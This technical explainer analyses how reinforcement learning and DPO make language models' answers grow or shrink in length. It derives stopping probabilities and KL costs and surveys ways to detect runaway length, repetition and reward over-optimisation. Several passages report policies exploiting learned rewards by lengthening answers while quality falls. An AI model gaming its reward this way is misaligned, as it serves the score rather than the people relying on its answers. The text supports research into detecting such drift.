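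The reference probability of an answer with n tokens is h · (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying by exp(c·n/β) and rescaling gives a distribution of the same form, in which the probability of continuing is (1 − h) · exp(c/β). So the optimum stops at each token with probability

1 − (1 − h) · exp(c/β).

The last two columns of the table add a limit of 1,000 tokens, on the assumption that an answer cut off there still earns c for each of its tokens.

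| c/β | Stopping probability per token | Mean length (tokens) | Whole-response KL (nats) | Mean length with the limit | Truncation rate with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 | 0 | 199 | 0.7% |
| 0.0025 | 0.25% | 399 | 0.30 | 339 | 4% |
| 0.004 | 0.10% | 988 | 2.4 | 478 | 10% |
| 0.0049 | 0.011% | 8,890 | 40 | 572 | 16% |
| 0.01 | no optimum | no optimum | no optimum | 903 | 50% |

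Without a length limit, the mean length is roughly 1/(h − c/β), so it rises steeply as c/β approaches h. Raising c/β from 0.004 to 0.0049, an increase of less than a quarter, makes answers nine times as long on average.

At c/β = −ln(0.995), or about 0.00501, the probability of continuing reaches 1. Above this point, Z is infinite and the objective has no optimum. A policy that always continues differs from the reference model by a log-ratio of 0.00501 nats per token. Each further token therefore adds c to the reward and 0.00501 · β to the penalty, so when c exceeds that penalty, a longer answer always scores higher on the objective.

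With a β of 0.05, the critical reward is one point for every 4,000 tokens. A length bias that small would be hard to detect in a reward model's scores. Real reward models don't keep adding points indefinitely. If all scores lie within a range R, the formula keeps the stopping probability above h · exp(−R/β), and an optimum exists. But with a range of one point and a β of 0.05, this lower bound is 485 million times smaller than h, and a stopping probability that low would rarely end an answer before the token limit.

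With a token limit, an optimum always exists, and nothing changes abruptly at the critical point. The truncation rate is about 17% there and rises smoothly to 50% at twice the critical strength.

These figures depend on how developers score a truncated answer. Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any answer without a stopping token, and note that this also encourages concise answers. Under such a rule, the soft value of continuing falls as the limit approaches, so the optimal stopping probability rises. Answers can still grow to fill most of the allowed length, but when β is small, nearly all of them end before the limit.

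### What extra length costs in KL

Whole-response KL adds up over an answer's tokens, and in the simplified model the sum has two parts. Suppose training multiplies the mean length by m. The stopping token is now m times less likely wherever it comes, which contributes −ln m. Each token before it is slightly more likely than under the reference model, by a log-ratio of about h − h/m, and there are about m/h of them, which contributes m − 1. The total cost is about

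m − 1 − ln m nats.

Doubling the mean length requires a KL divergence of 0.31 nats from the original model, and multiplying it by ten requires 6.7 nats. No other policy reaches the same mean length with a lower KL divergence, because the optimum has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with the same expected reward, and here the reward is length.

These are small amounts of KL. Under these assumptions, the growth from 100 to 230 tokens that Singhal and colleagues saw on WebGPT would need only 0.47 nats. A KL target of 8 nats, which the OpenAI researchers used in some of their 2019 experiments, would allow answers to grow about elevenfold if the policy used all of it to lengthen them. Even a policy that never stops has a KL of only 0.005 nats per token.

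How much the KL divergence from the reference model grows with length depends on how quickly long answers become rare under that model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the rewards are not heavy-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average reward.

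In the worked example, the distribution of lengths falls off exponentially, so it isn't heavy-tailed, and raising the mean length requires a substantial KL divergence from the reference model. That would change if the reference model's stopping probability fell with position, for instance as 2/(n + 200) at token n. The mean length would still be exactly 200 tokens, but a policy could double it with a KL divergence of only 0.0007 nats, by letting one answer in 10,000 run past a million tokens. With that reference model, the KL-penalised objective has no optimum for any positive reward for length, however large β is.

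The worked example also predicts that the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for an answer is linear in the answer's length, with slope c/β. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted such a line to answers from policies trained with DPO. Length explained more of the variation in the log-ratio in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and more when a larger β kept the policy close to its reference. The drift in the smallest model and in the models trained with a larger β was therefore closer to what a fixed reward per token would produce.

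### How the stopping probability falls during training

*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the individual steps by which training approaches the optimum. It concerns networks that choose how long to compute before giving an output, but the mathematics of stopping is the same. A training step changes the probability of stopping at a given depth according to how the payoff for stopping there compares with the payoff for continuing as the network currently would. If the network never reaches a depth, the probability of stopping there doesn't change. Without a penalty, the best stopping rule puts all its probability on the depths with the highest payoff.

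In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy much like the one in the worked example, but without a KL penalty. The policy has the same probability of stopping at every step, and each further step earns a positive reward on average. They prove that under idealised gradient ascent the stopping probability keeps falling towards zero, eventually at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the training time, and that the length approaches its cap.

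Their equations also suggest why length can seem to explode. While the cap is still far off and the reward per step is constant, the stopping probability falls at a nearly steady rate. Mean length is one over that probability, so it has only doubled when the probability has fallen by half, but has grown tenfold when the probability has fallen by 90%. A steady change in the policy therefore looks like slow growth in length followed by a sudden jump. Practical optimisers don't follow this idealised path exactly, so the predicted shape of the growth is more reliable than its predicted timing.

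Hou and colleagues trained recommender systems that lead a user towards a chosen item through a series of films or books, capped at ten items. With each of three rewards, the series grew to the cap within a few hundred training steps and became almost identical for all users, even though the objective included a KL penalty. They explain that early samples differ more in length than in quality, so a policy first learns to extend the series. The same could happen with language models, but a cap of ten steps is very different from one of several thousand tokens.

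Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, measured a language model's stopping probability directly. They trained a small Qwen3 model on its own answers to mathematics problems, guided by a larger model's probabilities. At the last position of each answer, the small model's probability for its usual stopping token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero, while many answers grew to the limit of 7,168 tokens. The training did not reward length. The two models usually stopped with different tokens, and the training suppressed the small model's. The measurement is good evidence that a collapse in stopping probability accompanies runaway length, but it doesn't show how often a learned reward causes such a collapse.

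### When text can end only at certain points

Unlike the model in the worked example, real models rarely stop anywhere but at a natural ending. In experiments with nested brackets, Newman and colleagues could tell with high accuracy from a network's internal states whether a string was allowed to end at that point. This worked even for networks trained without stopping tokens.

The formula with the soft value doesn't require a constant stopping probability, so it still holds at each position, but the figures in the worked example change. In the next table, the reference model can stop only at evenly spaced points, and its mean length is always 200.

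| Tokens between possible endings | Reference stopping probability at each | Mean length at c/β = 0.004 | Critical c/β | KL cost of doubling the length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 988 | 0.0050 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 799 | 0.0053 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 394 | 0.0069 | 0.52 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 258 | 0.0101 | 0.95 |

A reward for length has less effect where the ending is clear, because continuing past a clear ending adds a lot of KL. Even so, the critical point only doubles between the first row and the last.

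A policy can also write more without continuing past a clear ending. For example, it can announce ten reasons instead of three, and may then stop after the tenth with the same probability as the reference model. The general formula covers this case because the word "ten" becomes more likely when the soft value after it is higher. The average probability of stopping after the third reason falls, even if the probability of stopping after any given text is unchanged.

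The effect also varies by prompt. Suppose the reference model's answers average 200 tokens on some prompts and 1,000 on others, with a constant stopping probability in each group. At c/β = 0.0009, the optimal mean length rises from 200 to 244 tokens in the first group and from 1,000 to about 9,950 in the second. A reward that barely affects short answers can therefore push long ones to the limit, and an average over all prompts would hide the difference.

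Rare behaviour of the reference model matters even more. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a repetitive loop that stops with probability 0.0001 per token, the rest behave as in the worked example, and the length limit is 8,000 tokens. At c/β = 0.001, ordinary answers lengthen only from 200 to 250 tokens on average, but more than half of all answers at the optimum are loops. The critical point therefore depends on the slowest-ending text the reference model can produce, which is hard to infer from a typical answer. This example assumes that the reward favours repeated text as much as any other text, which a good reward model would not do.

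### Language models that never stop

Above the critical point, training lowers the stopping probability indefinitely. Researchers have studied whether a language model could end up never stopping, in work that does not refer to rewards.

As mentioned earlier, generation is certain to end if the hazards add up to infinity. Du and colleagues show that if the sum is finite and no single hazard equals 1, some texts never end. In their example, a small recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) has a stopping probability of 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t, and about 30% of its texts never end.

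Current language models are built on the Transformer, and Du and colleagues prove that in a Transformer of fixed depth the internal activations stay within a bounded region, however long the text is. The stopping probability therefore can't fall below some positive minimum, so plain sampling always ends eventually and the heavy-tailed lengths described above can't occur. In practice this guarantee may be weak, because a minimum of one in a million allows answers that average a million tokens.

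The guarantee also fails if the software does not sample from all the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial texts. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that each of these methods can run for ever on a model that would always end under plain sampling. This happens when the stopping token never ranks high enough to be eligible.

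To measure how often this happens, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and used greedy decoding to continue passages. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended. With recurrent networks and a limit of 1,500 tokens, plain sampling always ended, while greedy decoding failed to end on 12.4% of passages with one type of network and 1.5% with another.

One remedy is to keep the stopping token eligible at every step. Another is to build the model so that its stopping probability can only rise as the text gets longer. The second remedy eliminated GPT-2's failures to stop but raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 27.3. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) follows up this work with a design that doesn't require the stopping probability to keep rising.

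Greedy decoding can turn a moderate drift in the probability of stopping into a large change in length. Suppose the reference model stops at a natural ending with probability 0.6, and training lowers this to 0.4 while raising the probability of one other token to 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it goes from always stopping there to never stopping there, while plain sampling still stops there 40% of the time.

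A related problem occurs in models that reason at length before they answer, which must produce a marker to end their reasoning and sometimes fail to. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 that fall into a loop and use up the whole token budget without producing the marker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same failure in the 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose reasoning had to be capped at 32,000 tokens for testing. Larger models in the same families ended their reasoning much more reliably. The report suggests that the small ones may have had too little reinforcement learning on their own answers.

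A small amount of reinforcement learning may not be enough to stop a model from looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compared two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, one of which had a little extra reinforcement learning, and found about as many loops in both. None of these cases requires a reward for length. But if developers use such a model as the reference for further training, it already produces text that is slow to end, and a reward that favours length could make that text more common.

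Agents, which call a model many times during one task, can also fail to end the task itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that an agent in a runaway loop keeps reopening a question it had settled, making more and more calls of ordinary length. Each call ends normally, at least until late in the run. The hazard for the whole task, meaning the chance that it ends, has collapsed, but the length of single calls does not reveal this. After a further stage of training, only 0.3% of runs contained a call that hit an output limit.

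### Rewards that favour short answers

The same formula applies to a reward for brevity if c is negative. Continuing then lowers the reward, so stopping has a higher value than the soft value of the position, and the stopping probability rises. In the worked example, c/β = −0.005 raises the stopping probability from 0.5% to 1% and halves the mean length to 100 tokens.

A reward for length has an optimum only when c/β is below the critical point of 0.00501, but a penalty of any size has one. A c/β of −0.046 cuts the mean to 20 tokens. The KL divergence from the supervised model is then 1.4 nats, much less than the 6.7 nats for a tenfold increase. At the extreme, every answer is just the stopping token, and the divergence is −ln(0.005), or 5.3 nats. It would usually be larger in a real model, because a supervised model hardly ever stops before its first word.

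*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) reports both kinds of drift in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics. The answers grew until they reached the length limit in some settings and shrank in others, sometimes to as few as ten tokens. In one run, a part of the reward that checked for a whole number rose sharply as the answers shrank, which suggests that the policy was learning to give bare digits. That part of the reward didn't measure length, but answers that ended after a number scored well, and further text added nothing to the score.

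A limit on length can shorten answers by more than its designers intended. *DLER* (2025) gave no reward to answers longer than 4,000 tokens, and the policy settled at about 2,000. The formula predicts some of this extra shortening, because even well before the limit, continuing risks losing the whole reward, which lowers the soft value of continuing. *DLER* explains it by the mix of prompts. On hard prompts, all 16 sampled answers often exceeded the limit and scored zero, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts, and easy prompts with short answers dominated the training.

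The formula predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens shortened the mean answer only from 204 tokens to 170. In the constant-hazard model, a change that small would require a β of about 80, over a thousand times the 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used. With any ordinary β, the optimum would be an answer of a few tokens. Clear endings explain part of the gap, and training may also have stopped far short of the optimum. The experiment also used GRPO, which rescales rewards, so making a penalty larger has little further effect once it dominates the reward.

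## How the drift is detected

Most of the results so far give answer length as a mean, the easiest figure to log. But very different changes in a policy can produce the same mean. To find out what has drifted, developers need several other measurements, including some of the stopping probability.

### Answer lengths and the token limit

In an invented example, a model answers ten prompts with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. Before training, its answers are 120, 140, 160, 180, 190, 210, 220, 240, 260 and 280 tokens long. After one training run, the model gives nine of these answers unchanged but never ends the longest one. After a different training run, it makes every answer 36% longer.

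| | Before training | One endless answer | Every answer 36% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 200 | 272 | 272 |
| Median length | 200 | 200 | 272 |
| Truncation rate | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Mean length of the answers that ended | 200 | 191 | 272 |
| Mean length if the limit were 4,000 | 200 | 572 | 272 |

The two trained policies have the same mean, although the typical answer has changed in only one of them. For the policy with the endless answer, the mean depends mostly on the limit. It would be 3,372 with a limit of 32,000, so a low limit understates the problem. Leaving out the truncated answer is also misleading, because the mean falls to 191 and the answers seem to have become shorter.

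The same thing happens in real data. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on its tasks cut a model's mean answer length on a separate set of reasoning problems from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, with a limit of 32,000. The truncation rate fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. If each truncated answer used the full 32,000 tokens, the answers that ended averaged roughly 6,000 tokens both before and after training, so almost the whole fall in the mean came from fewer truncated answers.

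It is therefore better to look at the whole distribution of lengths, or at least the median and a high percentile. Comparing this distribution with the lengths in the preference data shows whether the reward model is extrapolating. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) plotted both distributions together in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and found that many of their policies' answers were far longer than those in the data.

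The truncation rate is the share of answers that reach the token limit without producing a stopping token. It doesn't register growth in length that stays below the limit, and small samples can miss rare failures. If 1% of answers never end, a batch of ten will include none 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A high truncation rate is not always a sign of collapse, and a sudden rise can be a better warning. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for the student's own answers. Early in training, about half of the smallest student's answers were truncated, yet its accuracy was improving. Later, within about 30 training steps, the truncation rate jumped to nearly 100% and accuracy collapsed.

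### Repetition

A truncated answer may be a long argument that ran out of room or a loop of repeated text. To tell them apart, Luo and colleagues compress the last 10,000 characters of each long answer with zlib, a standard compression program, and count the answer as repetitive if this tail shrinks more than tenfold. The share of repetitive answers was close to zero early in training and rose to between 30% and 60% at about the time truncation jumped.

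This test ignores short answers. For those, researchers count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) measures repetition for every n from 2 to 6. A common measure is the share of n-grams that already appeared earlier in the answer. If an answer consists of the same seven-token question written five times, it has 32 runs of four tokens but only 7 different ones, so the other 25 are repeats and the repetition rate is 78%. A loop that rewords the same point each time would score much lower.

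Average token probability is a poor way to detect loops. Luo and colleagues found that it rose under both the student and the teacher when repetition began, presumably because repeated text is easy to predict. It rose more under the teacher, so by this measure the student seemed to be moving closer to the teacher as its answers collapsed into repetition.

### Estimating KL

Whole-response KL is an average over every answer the policy could give, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. The usual estimate averages the log-ratios of a sample of answers from the policy. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative, which a true KL never is.

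The earlier example with a single position shows why. The policy stops with probability 0.05 and the reference model with 0.20, which gives a KL of 0.094 nats. The log-ratio is 0.17 for a sample in which the policy continues and −1.39 for one in which it stops. Ten samples that happen to include two stops average −0.14.

Many training programs keep the estimate from being negative by adding the reference probability divided by the policy probability, minus one, to each log-ratio. In the example, however, each "continue" now contributes 0.014 and each "stop" contributes 1.61, so the estimate is about as noisy as before. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL of the next-token distribution at every position in the sampled answers and sum the results. In the example, every sample then gives exactly 0.094. They prove that this method is also right on average and never noisier than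 plain sampling. It adds little computation, because the models already produce the probabilities it needs.

Even an exact KL doesn't show what has changed. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL and answer length. Some policies they trained with a length penalty and a small beta gave answers as short as those of policies trained with a large beta, but had a much higher KL from the reference model.

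Per-token KL makes short and long answers easier to compare, but it makes changes in stopping hard to see. In the constant-hazard model, doubling the mean length produces a KL of 0.31 nats, which is only 0.0008 nats per token. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a similar dilution in supervised fine-tuning meant to make a model finish its reasoning sooner. The tokens that ended the reasoning made up 0.34% of a loss averaged over all tokens, and the training had no effect.

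The result also depends on the averaging method. In the invented batch with a limit of 4,000, the endless answer contains 70% of all the tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly describe that one answer. Averaging within each answer first would give it a weight of 10%.

### Divergence by position

Comparing the models position by position shows where in an answer they differ. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) does this for models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using rewards that a program can check rather than a learned reward. The researchers ran the trained policy's answers through both the policy and the original model, then compared the next-token distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure averages the KL of each distribution from the midpoint between them. Unlike KL, it is the same in both directions and never exceeds 0.69.

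The divergence was highest near the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher again towards the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers varied widely around this pattern. In one trained model, over 83% of positions had a divergence near zero, and in another over 98% did.

This method is better at finding large changes at a few positions than small changes spread over many positions, such as a slightly lower stopping probability throughout an answer.

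### Comparing the reward with length and with a judge

Squaring the correlation between reward and length gives the share of the reward's variance that a linear relationship with length explains. Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, which corresponds to 52%. Fein and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for four of the reward models they tested, so length explains 7% to 22% of the variance in ranks for those models.

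This share depends on which answers are pooled. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined 1,200 answers from Google's Gemini models. Other models had scored these answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The rank correlation between this score and length was 0.18 across all the answers, or 3% of the variance. It was 0.55, or 30%, for one category of prompts and negative for another. *Poolwise* (2026) separates a reward's variance between prompts from its variance among answers to the same prompt, which is the part a policy can exploit by writing more. A set of five ratings explained 31% to 42% of the variance within prompts and 6% to 33% of the variance between them.

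A simple check is to count how often the reward model prefers the longest answer. *PIKA* (2025) reports that this happened for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and concludes that length was not the dominant factor. But choosing without regard to length would select the longest answer about 20% of the time, so the reward model still favoured longer answers. Neither figure shows whether those answers deserved their higher scores.

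The most direct test for over-optimisation is to plot the learned reward against an independent measure of quality throughout training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, Verma recommends first checking each component of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour.

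The comparison is less useful if the judge also favours length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same medical cases. From concise to detailed, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,520 for the other, and both models' scores rose with length. Longer answers have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, so some of the improvement may be real. Developers can run the same check before training by prompting the reference model for longer answers and measuring how much the judge's scores rise. Length-controlled evaluation, described earlier, can then remove part of the effect.

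A judge that looks only at the result can miss a failure to stop. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOPD*, trained a model whose task scores improved modestly while its truncation rate, repetition and mean length rose sharply. One answer they collected gives the correct solution and then repeats the same self-check 972 times.

### Stopping probability after a reference answer

Developers can also measure the stopping probability directly, since a model assigns one at every position. A low value is normal in mid-sentence, so a sensible place to measure it is just after a reference answer, meaning a known good answer to the prompt.

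In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children. They wanted it to stop going along with a child's mistakes, such as the claim that excavators have wings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese clinical dialogues, then applied DPO with 912 preference pairs. In each pair, one reply affirms the child's mistake or follows a change of subject, and the other handles the situation correctly. Most pairs differ by only a few edits, and the replies average about 15 characters.

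Another therapist model was trained with TD-DPO, a corrected version of DPO that changes the weights of tokens in the rejected reply. Tokens that differ from the preferred reply count double, and tokens the two replies share count half. This is meant to change the model's judgement without disturbing the rest of its language.

For each of 182 test conversations, Lai and colleagues gave the model the full reference reply and recorded its probability of stopping there. They then let the model continue for 16 tokens, always taking the most probable one, and recorded the stopping probability after each. At each of these 17 points, they calculated the median probability across conversations and the share of conversations in which the probability had not yet passed a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5.

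The DPO model was much less likely than the supervised model to stop at the end of the reference reply, and its median stopping probability stayed lower throughout the continuation. It also had more conversations in which the stopping probability never passed either threshold, 0.3 or 0.5. TD-DPO almost matched the supervised model at 0.3. At 0.5 it did slightly worse than the supervised model but much better than DPO.

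The models' own replies to the test conversations showed the same pattern:

| | Supervised | DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that avoid going along with the child (judged by GPT-4.1) | 58.2% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 9.5 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| Replies of 30 tokens or more | 2.2% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Repetition rate (runs of four tokens) | 1.0% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

A developer who watched only the first row would have thought DPO had succeeded. The mean length nearly doubled, but the typical reply may not have changed. The number of replies with at least 30 tokens rose from 4 to 19, and if those 15 additional replies each grew by 100 tokens, they would account for the entire rise in the mean.

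The threshold of 0.5 has a clear meaning for greedy decoding, which always stops when the stopping probability is higher than that, but it means less for plain sampling. A model that stops with probability 0.29 at each of the 17 positions never passes either threshold, yet 99.7% of its answers would end by the last position. A low stopping probability just after the reference reply may also mean that the model would normally add another sentence. Following the continuation helps distinguish this from a failure to stop.

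Lai and colleagues found that DPO changed the probabilities of the shared tokens more than TD-DPO did. Two other ways of weighting the tokens also caused more of this drift than TD-DPO did, and both made replies longer and more repetitive. These results support a link between the drift and the failure to stop, but they don't prove that one caused the other.

The study covers a single clinical-dialogue setting, and its stopping measurements come from one base model. The study's replies are also unusually short. A sixteen-token window is longer than a typical reply in this setting but covers only about a sentence of a long reasoning answer, so it might be too short for other tasks.

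### Stopping probability in the policy's own answers

Measuring the probability of stopping at the end of the policy's own answers requires no reference answer. Yang and colleagues sum the probabilities of all the stopping tokens at the last position of each answer and call this the total stopping mass. The sum is important because a model can switch from one stopping token to another without becoming less likely to stop. A graph of the old token alone would then wrongly suggest that the probability of stopping had collapsed.

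The total stopping mass and the share of answers that end naturally are separate measures, but truncation affects both. When an answer ends naturally, the mass at its last position is usually high because the model stopped there. The last position of a truncated answer may fall in mid-sentence, where even a model that had not drifted would rarely stop. Suppose the mass averages 0.9 at natural endings and zero at truncated ones. If the truncation rate rises from 0% to 40%, the overall average falls from 0.90 to 0.54 with no change at the natural endings. Truncation may therefore explain part of the fall from 0.8 to nearly zero that Yang and colleagues saw for a single token. Reporting natural and truncated endings separately would show how much.

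All these measurements can look normal when answers end too soon. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving a small Qwen3 model 500 problems, of which it failed 236. A copy of the model that could see the reference solutions solved 210 of those, and in 93 cases the failed answer was shorter than the copy's. The researchers removed the stopping token from these short answers and let the copy continue. It wrote more in 51 cases and reached the correct answer in 34, which is 37% of the short failures and 14% of all failures. Since the copy had seen the solutions, the test shows that these 34 answers could still be continued to a correct result, but not that the original model could have done so alone.

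### From pattern to cause

Some stopping failures have nothing to do with a reward. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model that answered correctly and then added unrelated text. In about 60% of these cases, the extra text began with the marker for a new web document. The training program had left the stopping token out of the loss, so the model had not been trained to predict it at this stage.

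The same pattern can have several causes, so the table also gives a check for each.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers that end properly | A reward that favours length, or prompts that need more detail | Correlation between reward and length within prompts; a judge's view at equal length |
| Steady median, but rising mean and truncation rate | A few answers that never end | The truncated answers themselves |
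| Correct answer followed by repetition | A collapse in stopping probability | Total stopping mass just after the correct answer |
| Correct answer followed by unrelated text | A model that never learned to predict its stopping token | Whether the training loss includes that token |
| Answer cut short by the limit, without repetition | A limit too low for the task, or general growth in length | The same prompts with a higher limit |
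| Answer that ends before it is complete | A penalty on length, or too high a stopping probability | Whether the answer improves if the model has to continue |
| Rising reward and falling quality at a steady length | Over-optimisation of something other than length | Each part of the reward separately, and a sample of answers |

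## Length growth in direct preference optimisation

DPO also lengthens answers, and their quality also falls if training goes too far, even though DPO uses no separate reward model and never scores a newly written answer. The cause is the implicit reward, which comes from the policy's log-ratio for each answer. Training fits this reward to the pairs in the data, and the network generalises it to every other possible answer. Because the policy and the implicit reward come from the same network, an answer whose implicit reward is too high is automatically too probable. In PPO, a mistake in the reward model affects the policy only once the policy samples an answer that benefits from it.

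*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which now covers work up to September 2025, concludes that the implicit reward generalises less well to prompts unlike the training data than a separate reward model does. The implicit reward is also more sensitive to wrong labels.

### Answers twice as long as the data

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences, one of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness and the other of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. They were longest with the smallest of three beta values, 0.05.

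To find out why answers grow longer, Park and colleagues measured how well length explained variance in the implicit reward. Length explained almost none of the variance on the answers in the data, but between 30% and 46% on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the length bias comes mainly from extrapolation beyond the data, as it can with a separate reward model.

However, part of this correlation would appear in any policy that has drifted. On the policy's own answers, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Suppose a policy has changed only its choice of words, by 0.05 nats per token, and stops as the reference model does. The average log-ratio is then 5 for its 100-token answers and 10 for its 200-token answers, although the policy has no preference for length. The doubling in length is therefore better evidence of a length bias than the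 share of variance.

On the conversations, with a beta of 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the supervised model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point, and further training raised only the length and the KL divergence. Other users of DPO had noticed that it stops improving models after a few hundred steps. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's preference for long answers explains the early peak.

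### A length term in the loss

Park and colleagues correct for length by charging α points of reward per token. Training should then maximise

expected reward − α · expected length − β · KL(π ‖ ref).

The earlier derivation still works with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of the reward, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The optimum is

opt(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

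r(x, y) = β · log(opt(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula as before, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β · log(π(preferred|x) / ref(preferred|x)) − β · log(π(rejected|x) / ref(rejected|x)) + α · (|preferred| − |rejected|) ).

If the preferred answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. Park and colleagues used an α of 0.01 in some of their runs on the conversations. At that value, the pair's initial weight in training falls from 0.50 to 0.38 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

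The resulting policies wrote only slightly longer answers than the supervised model. At a given beta, the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate on either dataset, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. When training made two passes through the conversations, the win rate kept improving, and the final policy beat ordinary DPO with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL.

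These lengths are far from the objective's optimum. If the reference model stops with constant probability at each token and averages 80 tokens, and people are indifferent to length, then with an α of 0.01 and a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy would average about nine tokens. DPO trains only on particular pairs, and the policy evidently did not reach that optimum by fitting them.

The correction may also work less well over repeated rounds of training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied it to iterative DPO, which collects new answers between rounds, and found only a limited reduction in length. Even if length fell substantially, the policy might have started to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to rule this out. They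 recommend measuring other traits, such as confidence and flattery, in the trained policy's answers.

### Quality rises and then falls

Length is not the only thing DPO can over-optimise. In their 2024 work on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven betas and three losses. If u is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the losses are:

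| Method | Loss | Effect of widening the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(u) | The loss always falls |
| IPO | (u − 1)² | The loss falls until u = 1, then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | The loss falls until u = 1, then stays at zero |

GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. At small betas, policies usually performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline.

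IPO over-optimised the least, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, although widening the gap no longer reduces its loss once u reaches 1. The smallest model reached a much higher KL than the others at the same beta, and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL fits about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that this particular formula is correct.

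Within a model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking preferred answers was clearly related to the win rate, so a developer could not have used either to find where the win rate peaked. Developers therefore have to judge newly generated answers during training, even though DPO itself does not need them.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried the length term on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. At low KL, the policy with the length term did worse than the one without it. Removing the incentive for length therefore does not remove over-optimisation.

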